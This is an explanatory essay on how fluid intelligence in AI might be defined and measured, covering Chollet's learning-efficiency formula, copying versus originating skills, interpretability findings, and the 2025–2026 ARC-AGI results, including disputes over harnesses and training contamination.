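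Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, also starts from results but accounts for the resources used to achieve them. In his blog post *Optimization*, he measures a system's power by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of power. To measure intelligence, he suggests dividing power by the resources used, or measuring how much earlier optimisation the system needed. If two programs each find a timetable in the best 1/1,024 of all timetables, both exert 10 bits of power. One that takes 5 minutes achieves 2 bits per minute, and one that takes 100 minutes achieves 0.1. In the title of his post of 28 October 2008, which *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises, he adds that the optimisation should work across domains.

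Yudkowsky's ratio does not require the task to be new. His two ways of counting resources can also give opposite results for a language model. A trained model may solve a problem in seconds, which makes it efficient if one counts only the resources used on that problem. Counting the earlier optimisation as well means including the entire training run.

### How to count pretraining

The same choice arises for learning efficiency. Suppose, in invented units, that a person brings 100 units of priors to a new game and needs 10 units of practice to play it well. A model brings 10,000 units from pretraining and needs 5 units of practice. Both end up equally good, so the skill gained is 1 for each.

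| What one counts | Person | Model | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors and practice | 1/110 | 1/10,005 | Person, by a factor of about 91 |
| Practice only | 1/10 | 1/5 | Model, by a factor of 2 |

Chollet counts only the information that bears on the task, so his totals match neither row. Most of what a model learns in pretraining, such as French verbs or case law, is no help with a new game. If 40 of the person's 100 units and 60 of the model's 10,000 are relevant, the person's total is 50 and the model's is 65, which puts the person slightly ahead. If only 30 of the model's units are relevant, its total is 35 and the model is ahead. (The full formula would also adjust for generalisation difficulty.) The ranking depends on whether 0.3 or 0.6 per cent of the pretraining was relevant, and nobody can estimate that with any confidence.

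One argument for leaving pretraining out is that an employer who wants to know how quickly someone will learn a job does not count their years at school. Pretraining also happens once and serves many tasks. If the model's 10,000 units serve 10,000 different tasks, each task's share is one unit, and the model's total of 6 is lower than the person's 10 units of practice alone. But if pretraining is not counted, a developer can improve a model's measured learning efficiency just by adding data about the kind of task evaluators will use, which is what Chollet wanted to rule out. His formula starts the system afresh on each task and counts the relevant priors every time, although he says one could extend it to systems that keep learning from task to task.

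*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a different rule, which compares AI systems as if data and computing resources were unlimited, so that only their learning algorithms differ. This removes the advantage of a larger training set. But no one can observe a system under those conditions, or separate a person's learning from a lifetime of limited data.

In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He argues that a test for people and machines should assume the knowledge that people have at birth, and that machines that start with more "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Read literally, this excludes every pretrained language model from a fair comparison with people.

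A forecaster who requires human-level learning efficiency therefore has to decide what to count before giving a date. The model in the example has already met the requirement if only practice counts, but if everything counts, it could take over most paid work and still fall short by a factor of 91.

### What evolution gave people

Chollet treats the knowledge people are born with as priors rather than experience, and he doesn't count the time evolution took to produce it. He expects the amount to be modest, because evolution encodes information in genes slowly and can capture only features of the world that stay the same for very long periods. Following Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology, he lists four kinds of innate knowledge, which concern objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

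He makes an exception for innate ways of learning, which he argues should not be corrected for because they are part of the intelligence one wants to measure. But he concedes that the boundary is subjective. For example, the brain mechanisms people use to find their way around could count as knowledge of space or as a specialised way of learning about it. The formula, however, corrects for anything in the initial system that shortens the description of the solution, including innate ways of learning.

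This exception is important for language models, because pretraining may teach a model not only facts but also how to learn from examples. If half of the 10,000 units in the example were ways of learning, one could argue for removing 5,000 from the model's total on the same grounds. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) raises the related problem of how much weight to give structural priors relative to earlier experience when comparing agents. Chollet's formula weights them equally, adding them bit for bit.

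Yudkowsky's alternative of counting earlier optimisation would add evolution to the person's total. That total could be enormous, because he regards evolution as a very inefficient optimiser that used far more time and material than human engineers do. But language models learn from text written by people, who are products of evolution, so one could add evolution to the model's total as well. The comparison would then again depend on the much smaller amounts of optimisation that came after evolution.

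### New puzzles of a familiar kind

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation is to new cases of a known task, broad generalisation is to a whole family of related tasks that the designers did not foresee, and extreme generalisation is to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In Chollet's terms, a model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles and then solves a new one would be generalising only locally. A video game level that no one has played before is also a local test if it comes from a level generator that the developers know.

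Chollet also requires the task to be new to the system's developers. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each puzzle could be new to such a program, but its developer had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type, so Chollet attributes the intelligence to the developer.

It is hard to say how new a particular puzzle is to a language model. Suppose a puzzle requires reflecting a shape and then recolouring it according to its size. A model has practised reflection on a thousand puzzles and recolouring on another thousand, but has never had to combine them. Under the formula, the generalisation difficulty is the number of bits needed to join the two operations, as a share of the whole solution, and is probably small. It would be larger for a person who has seen neither operation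 in a puzzle. Calculating either figure requires knowing the shortest solution and all the relevant knowledge and skills the test-taker already had.

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had no measure of his puzzles' generalisation difficulty, and he proposed to estimate it from how well many people did on each one. But his formula makes difficulty depend on the system being tested, so human results could not show how hard a puzzle is for a model with different training.

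### Computing power and money

Chollet's formula does not count how much computation a system uses. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as factors that one could add, but he considered efficiency with information the most useful guide for research at the time. A system that writes 50,000 tokens about a puzzle gets no penalty if it sees no more examples than a person does. It can also replace insight with search, by generating a million candidate programs and keeping those that fit the three examples provided. Chollet sketches a solver for his puzzles that generates candidate programs and selects among them, though he does not expect the simplest program that fits to be the right one every time.

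Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computation out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They consider intelligence per unit of computation a worthwhile goal for engineers, but a separate quantity. A commenter on *Optimization* takes the opposite view, arguing that if one ignores time, resources and the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try every possibility, which hardly anyone would call intelligent.

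Including computation would require an exchange rate between examples and calculations. Money would provide one, but then an unchanged model would count as more intelligent whenever computer chips became cheaper. Cost matters more straightforwardly for an outcome definition of AGI, since employers have little reason to replace a worker with a system that costs more. A forecaster can include that cost in estimating *W*, the date at which AI systems can do most paid work, without deciding whether it belongs in the definition of intelligence.

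### Who chooses the tasks

The evaluator decides which tasks to include and how much weight each gets, and either decision can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person scores 1.0 for efficiency in learning to solve visual puzzles and 0.3 for learning new programming languages, while a model scores 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the person leads 0.65 to 0.40. If programming languages count four times as much as puzzles, the model leads 0.52 to 0.44.

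Chollet accepts that the choice of tasks is subjective and says that intelligence has no meaning apart from a range of tasks. He recommends tasks within human experience. The No Free Lunch theorem, which he cites, shows that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so any useful method must favour some problems over others. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

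Legg and Hutter included all computable environments in their measure to avoid a human frame of reference. The measure still depends on a choice of programming language, because an environment's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. They acknowledge that a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages.

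Even when limited to human experience, the tasks range from coloured grids to tax law. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Chollet's standard for a good test addresses this by asking designers to show that success on the test predicts success on a range of real tasks. In 2019 he said that nobody had yet established this for his own puzzles.

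### From formula to measurement

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because no computer program can find the algorithmic complexity of every string. Chollet hoped for a computable approximation. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no computable function stays within a fixed margin of the true complexity for all strings. (Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from it.)

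Gurevich adds that generalisation difficulty depends heavily on the programming language. It is a ratio of two complexities. If these were 1 bit and 100 bits in one language, the difficulty would be 0.01. In another language, where every program needed an extra million bits, the ratio would be 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, and the same task would have almost the maximum difficulty. Gurevich accepts that one can fix a language in advance and choose one with little built-in information, but the result will still depend on that choice. He concludes that the mathematics is an inspiration for Chollet's approach, not its foundation.

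He also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, about the definition. Valiant replied by asking what real-world phenomenon it describes, since people use the word "intelligence" for so many things. Gurevich doubts that intelligence is only learning efficiency but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiency is a sign of it. Valiant's question has a better answer for fluid intelligence. The phenomenon is the one in the basic definition, solving problems for which one has no learned solution.

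Researchers can test learning efficiency without the formula by comparing systems that start with the same knowledge and counting how much practice each needs. Chollet suggests taking a system trained on one video game, giving it variants with new rules that its developers have not seen, and measuring how much experience it needs to reach a set standard in each. He notes that a strong human player of the battle game Dota 2 can often play well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt. The same method could show which of two language models learns faster if both had been pretrained on the same data. Comparing a system with a person would show how much practice each needed, but not how much of the difference came from what they already knew.

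## Fluid intelligence as the process that produces skills

The third definition of fluid intelligence concerns the process that produces skills, which writers on AI understand in two ways. Some equate it with reasoning at run time, as opposed to knowledge stored in the weights. Others ask whether the system produced a skill itself or copied it from people who did. Researchers can measure the benefit of run-time reasoning fairly easily, but that benefit changes whenever developers retrain the model. It is much harder to establish where a skill came from.

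### Stored knowledge and run-time reasoning

The essay that compares language models with AlphaGo defines crystallised intelligence as how well a system performs with very little computation, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence as how much it improves when it uses all the computation available. If a model solves 30 per cent of a set of problems when it has to answer at once and 85 per cent when it can reason at length, its fluid intelligence on those problems is the difference, 55 percentage points.

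In AlphaGo, a policy network immediately proposed promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. Tree search used both to work through possible moves and replies, focusing mostly on the lines that looked best. The policy network's proposals, learned at first from the games of human experts, were crystallised intelligence, and the improvement that search made on them was fluid intelligence.

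But the results of search can become training data. AlphaGo played against itself, using search to choose its moves, and its developers trained the networks on those games. The policy network could then immediately propose moves that had previously required a search, and searches that started from these better proposals found even better moves. Its successor, AlphaZero, went through the same cycle starting from only the rules of the game, without human examples.

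Suppose one round of this training had the following effect on how often the system finds the best move (the numbers are invented):

| | Network alone | With search | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| After training | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The system plays better with the same search procedure, yet its measured fluid intelligence has halved. As with Chollet's formula, a figure may be low only because the system had little left to work out.

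Language models go through a similar cycle. Developers have a model write many chains of reasoning, keep the good ones, and train the same model or a smaller one on them. The trained model may then solve a problem in one line that used to take pages of reasoning.

This definition is easy to apply because a researcher can run the same model with different limits on its reasoning and compare the scores, without knowing what it was trained on. But the comparison shows only when the computation happened, not whether the solution was new to the model, since its reasoning may be a well-practised routine. The essay acknowledges that its two kinds of intelligence are hard to separate in people, because thinking relies on concepts one already has. For instance, mathematicians who understand existing theorems well find it easier to prove new ones.

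### Where a skill came from

The LessWrong contributor who asked in spring 2026 why anyone would forecast an AGI without fluid intelligence is more interested in where ideas come from. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas it copies. He argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word "chair" to the idea. A mind can originate an idea even if someone else had it first.

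In the 2026 thread, he turned this into a causal model with two parts. General intelligence is what people are born with and use to work things out, and performance intelligence is the ability to do things well. His argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence produces performance, but other processes can produce it too. Board-game programs play superbly through something close to brute-force search.
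2. People acquire their performance by using general intelligence and by copying others. Adults at the top of their field, including the floor manager of a shop, then rely mostly on what they have already acquired.
3. A person who performs well must therefore have general intelligence, so in people performance is evidence of it.
4. Human writing records a vast amount of human performance, and a language model can learn to reproduce it.
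5. The model can then perform well over a similarly wide range of tasks without having what produced the performance in people.

The everyday inference from skill to intelligence therefore fails for language models. Suppose 90 per cent of candidates with general intelligence would pass a certain exam. If only 1 per cent of those without it would pass, a pass multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 90, which raises a 50 per cent probability to about 99 per cent. If 80 per cent of those without it would pass because they can copy, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the probability from 50 to about 53 per cent. This argument weakens the evidence that models have general intelligence, but it is not evidence that they lack it. Tsvi thinks they probably have only fragments of it, but says it is unclear how much is missing.

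The third step needs some defence because people also copy a great deal. It holds only if copying takes general intelligence in people, as it might when a child has to guess what a new word refers to. The fifth step is more doubtful, because the easiest way to reproduce a very large number of human answers may be to learn the process that generated them. The contributor whom Tsvi had questioned made a similar point when he said that GPT-4 reasons better than he would have expected if earlier models had memorised only shallow patterns.

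That contributor broadly accepted Tsvi's model but thought that much more of current systems' skill came from reinforcement learning than from copying. Abram, who debates Tsvi in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, explains that this matters because a model that only imitates text is limited by what people can write in quantity, whereas reinforcement learning can teach it methods that nobody wrote down. The fourth step doesn't cover skills acquired this way.

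Tsvi accepts that language models, like board-game programs, have some skills that they neither copied nor produced with general intelligence. He expects these skills to cover a narrower range than the copied ones. An observer who sees both kinds in the same model might credit it with originating skills across the whole range.

How much reinforcement learning adds is also disputed. Participants in the thread discussed a finding that a model can solve more problems before this training than after it, given enough attempts at each problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning might therefore mostly make rare successes common. One participant replied that the model underlying GPT-4o would surely need far more than 1,000 attempts to solve the hardest mathematics problems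 that GPT-5.1 solves. If this guess is right, it means little in practice to say that the ability was already there.

Tsvi doubts that "fluid" and "crystallised" are especially clear or useful terms, and says he uses them because other people do. He prefers to talk about general intelligence, in a sense close to Yudkowsky's ratio of optimisation power to resources. His categories also differ from the essay's. When a model reasons through 50,000 tokens to solve a puzzle, the essay counts the improvement as fluid intelligence. Tsvi instead lists reasoning at run time as another source of performance, which may or may not involve general intelligence.

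### Looking inside the networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a network and alter them to see how its output changes. They can sometimes tell whether a network has stored answers or learned a procedure. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews this work and distinguishes two ways of understanding a principle. A model has crystallised understanding if it learned the principle in training, and fluid understanding if it can discover a new one and apply it on the spot.

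Their main example of crystallised understanding is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps round to 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Nanda's team found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two rotations and gives each possible answer *c* a score of

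cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is how many times faster than the basic clock the rotation turns. The correct answer always scores 1. With *k* = 1, the numbers next to it score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. With *k* = 40 they score only −0.61, but some wrong answers further away score highly. The network adds up the scores from five different speeds, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

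The network had seen only sums and their answers, yet it learned a procedure for computing the answers. This counts against the idea that a system trained on the products of thought can learn only those products. But the task was tiny, and the procedure is fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz present no comparable circuit (a part of a network that carries out a particular computation) for fluid understanding. They instead cite performance on Chollet's ARC puzzles.

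Other researchers have looked for circuits that infer a rule from examples in the prompt. They usually give the model triples of unrelated words, such as "lamp, river, lamp", followed by an incomplete one, such as "stone, cloud". The triples all follow either ABA, which makes the answer "stone", or ABB, which makes it "cloud". Because the words are arbitrary, the model can't find the answer by association.

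*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identifies a three-stage circuit for such rules in Llama3-70B. Early components convert the words into abstract symbols (A or B) according to which words match. Middle-layer components predict which symbol comes next, and later ones retrieve the word that the symbol stands for.

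Wessel (2026) reports in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that this circuit is already in place before the model sees any examples. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, completed 17 per cent of ABA patterns correctly after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Copying the activity of the circuit's components from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. In prompts with no examples, where the model could not know the rule, copying the activity of 16 of 208 components raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent. Copying activity from ABB prompts made the model follow ABB instead.

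So when the model appears to learn a rule from examples, it seems mostly to be activating a procedure it had already learned in training. On Tsvi's view, that looks more like using a skill than producing one. It also counts as crystallised under the essay's definition because the model answers in a single pass, even though the pattern is one it has just met, in words it may never have seen together. The rules are very simple, however. Wessel found the same amplification in letter-string puzzles but leaves open whether it extends to richer reasoning.

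Training data seems to determine whether a network develops such a procedure. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. To test for abstract symbols, they swapped a network's internal representation of A for that of B and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. They compared networks that had reached 95 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of 100 words. Those trained on two rules switched 5 per cent of the time and those trained on ten rules switched 95 per cent of the time, so networks that answer equally well can work differently inside. More varied data also encouraged abstract symbols in networks with a much simpler design than a language model's, so the effect doesn't depend on the usual architecture.

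Large language models also use several mechanisms at once. In an example Beckmann and Queloz cite, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the total is about 92 and partly by working out that it ends in 5. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even success on a wide range of tests cannot show whether a model relies on a general principle or on many shallow rules of thumb.

They also describe an attempt by Merullo and colleagues to separate these mechanisms by distinguishing weights that matter for only a few inputs from weights that many inputs depend on. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and the ability to answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text. This is probably the closest anyone has come to physically separating knowledge from reasoning in a language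 model. But both sets of weights come from training, so the remaining weights may hold widely useful skills rather than the ability to produce new ones.

### Testing for an unknown process

Nobody can search a network for general intelligence as Tsvi understands it, because nobody has described its mechanism. His earlier post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes it by what it achieves, the ability to "figure out how to figure stuff out". One can still test for its consequences. In his debate with Abram, Tsvi lists three signs that present systems lack it: they do badly on truly novel tasks, they need far more data than people, and they can do much less with their skills than a person with the same skills could.

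Each of these signs is difficult to use. Judging novelty requires knowing what was in the training data. The amount of data a system needs is a measure of learning efficiency, so using it requires counting what the system already knew, which is difficult. No person has all of a language model's skills, so that comparison is a thought experiment. Abram agrees that the three signs describe current models but doubts that they are permanent. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which language models reached roughly the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much language as a person encounters.

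Controlling the training data gives a better test. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each word appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with these roles reversed. Networks with a small vocabulary did almost perfectly on ordinary test items but failed on the reversed ones, while those with larger vocabularies passed both. The researchers could expose the shortcut through behaviour alone because they had put it in the data themselves. Similarly, the training data for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, excluded every game that began with a particular move. The model still chose legal moves in those games, so it could not have been repeating memorised games.

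In principle, a company could do the same with a large language model by removing everything about some subject from its training data and seeing whether the model could develop the subject itself. This would be expensive, and removing every trace would be hard because most subjects come up throughout the data. If the model succeeded, researchers could rule out copying even if they disagreed about the mechanism. They couldn't rule out a narrow process that happened to suit that subject, as search suits Go, so they would have to repeat the test in many unrelated fields. They would then be measuring how readily a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition. If two systems did equally well on all such tests, researchers would have to examine their internals to tell whether one had general intelligence and the other a large collection of narrower methods,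 and to do that they would need to know what general intelligence looks like in a network.

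## What the ARC-AGI results show

François Chollet designed his ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test fluid intelligence in the sense of learning efficiency. AI systems have come close to the maximum score on all three versions. The latest version consists of small computer games without instructions, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played them in about as few moves as people need. This is good evidence that a model can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar world while acting in it. But the score does not adjust for how much the model had practised on similar games in training.

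### The three versions

A task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. In a simple invented example, the first grid contains several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. The second grid is the same except that the inside of every closed outline is yellow. The test-taker therefore has to fill in only the closed outlines in the new grid. The rule depends on ideas such as "inside" and "outside", which people understand without schooling.

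ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires several steps of reasoning. In another invented example, a strip along the top of the grid pairs one dot with red and two dots with green. Below it are grey shapes with one, two or three holes. In the solution, the shapes with one hole turn red, those with two turn green and those with three disappear. The test-taker has to notice that the strip is a key, that its dots stand for holes and that a shape without an entry in the key must be removed. A task takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That paper presents the third version and comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests and related competitions.

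ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. A game might start with a small block that moves when the player presses a key, a closed door with a symbol on it, and a different symbol at the bottom of the screen. While exploring, the player moves the block onto a white tile, and the symbol at the bottom turns 90 degrees. After two more visits to the tile, the symbols match, the door opens and the level ends. The next level might add a tile that changes the symbol's colour, and later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

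The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, judging two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs joined together. This check applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, which measures knowledge by program length. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the competition.

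Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

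### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The score for a level depends on *h*, the number of actions in the human baseline, and *a*, the number the AI system took:

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1 per cent. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Because testing the leading models costs tens of thousands of dollars, the foundation ends a run once a model has used about five times the human number of actions. Any level a model completes in an official test therefore gets at least about 4 per cent. The system in the first example would be stopped after 50 actions and get nothing.

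To set the baseline, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by how many actions they took and picks the upper median, the third-best of four or five people. Because the ranking leaves out people who gave up, the baseline represents a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical person.

Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent. Speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others but not for failure, because the score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A system that beats the baseline by 15 per cent or more gets the maximum for a level, 1.15² = 1.32. (The paper's text puts this maximum at 115 per cent,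 but its equation gives 132.) By the equation, a system that gets the maximum on the first four levels could take two thirds more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100 per cent for the game.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time between them. The score accounts for practice but not for prior knowledge, whereas Chollet's formula accounts for both.

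*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its previous competition, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as efficiency in learning. But a player also uses actions to carry out a solution after discovering it. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 50 actions, the human baseline is 60 and a model takes 120. The model used 70 extra actions, seven times as many as the person's 10, but its score of 25 per cent is based on total actions, of which it used only twice as many. The scores are therefore a rough measure of how fast a system learns, especially on levels with long solutions.

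### From 0 per cent to near the maximum

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC competition. The winning program solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

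The foundation credits reasoning at run time with giving language models their first non-zero fluid intelligence. It points out that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, such models scored 0 per cent and reasoning systems reached only single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on this version, put the best systems at about 3 per cent in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize reported, the winner of that year's competition had reached 24 per cent at $0.20 per task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 37.6 per cent and a system from the company Poetiq 54 per cent. In the spring of 2026, the news site The Decoder described the first two versions of ARC-AGI as effectively saturated, largely because of better harnesses. That September, OpenAI gave 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2 in its own table.

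ARC-AGI-3 was meant to restore the gap between people and machines, and it did so for about four months. The official scores on the standard harness were:

| Model | Developer | Time of result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | March 2026 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | March 2026 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.5% |
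| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The foundation published both results on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the separate 2026 competition, developers have to publish their solutions, and entries are scored on hidden games. ARC Prize has announced the winners of the first of two interim prizes, for entries up to 30 June, and described their methods without giving scores. The winning team, Tufa Labs, used an open model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running small Python programs. The team found that the model did worse with tools they had designed by hand. The developer of the third-placed entry had built software to generate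 and compare several possible actions, but he got his best result with all of it switched off. The final results are due on 4 December 2026, according to ARC Prize.

ARC-AGI-3 is already less useful for comparing the leading models because they all score close to 100 per cent. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* did not include ARC-AGI-3 in its table of ten benchmarks.

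### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI published its post about the two settings in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent. The standard harness keeps the model's replies but deletes the private reasoning behind them, and it drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. After every move, Sol therefore had to work out the game again from a list of earlier moves and its own brief notes, and in a long game it lost some of those too.

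OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning. The other, called compaction, condenses a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Both figures are for the 25 public games. The official 7.8 per cent is for the semi-private games, which are harder. OpenAI is right that the settings roughly tripled the score, but 38.3 per cent is not a corrected version of 7.8. It also doesn't support The Decoder's report that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.2 per cent is an official score on the semi-private games.

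Allowing these settings seems fair. A person playing one of these games remembers why they made their last move. Someone who forgot this after every move and had only a log and a few notes would also play badly, but one would call that a failure of memory rather than reasoning. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings as long as they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models run with different settings, but considered it acceptable if companies report the settings and costs clearly.

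The foundation then tested Astra both ways. It calls the second harness the Provider Adapter. The table shows scores and total costs at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
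| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning made Astra's runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves. On the standard harness, it also raised the score by 24 points. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

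This result fits poorly with the definition of fluid intelligence as the improvement a system gets from run-time reasoning. With the adapter, run-time reasoning adds about three points, although the system learns the games almost as efficiently as the test can measure. However, the "none" setting doesn't remove all computation. The model still makes many moves in sequence, sees the result of each one and can write in its replies, so it may do some of its reasoning across moves instead of in a longer chain.

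TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the adapter, to Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase over Sol, a model from the same company.

The adapter supplies general memory, but a harness can also contain human knowledge about how to play. The foundation had researchers build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested these on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87, and 0 per cent without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent either way. TR87 is not one of the three games the foundation lists as the researchers' targets, so these results show that help designed for a few games can work very well on one other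 game and not at all on another. That is weaker evidence than a clean contrast between familiar and unfamiliar games would be for the foundation's claim that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The TR87 result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and operate the controls well enough to win, given the right strategy.

Other models have since scored close to the maximum with harnesses. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with one built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents, an open-source project for running agents, reports 99.95 per cent with the same model. If these results would hold on games the developers had never seen, Opus 5 already had most of the necessary ability in July and mainly lacked a harness for using it. Scores on the public games can't establish that they would. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported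 100 per cent on the public set, at a cost of $2,986, and the foundation itself released a program that gets 100 per cent there by replaying human moves.

### Training on similar tasks

A model might also do well because its developers trained it on many tasks of the same kind. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". In its paper, the foundation describes how this could work. A model generates new puzzles in the style of the test and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, most test items will be similar to ones the model has trained on.

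The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Language models receive ARC tasks as grids of digits, and the foundation did not mention ARC-AGI in its prompt or explain which colour each digit stands for. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. It must therefore have learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data.

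The episode shows that the model was familiar with the puzzle format, so its success on new puzzles may be only local generalisation in Chollet's sense. It does not show that the model had seen the private tasks. The colour code has appeared alongside public tasks for years, and knowing it does not help a model find a puzzle's rule.

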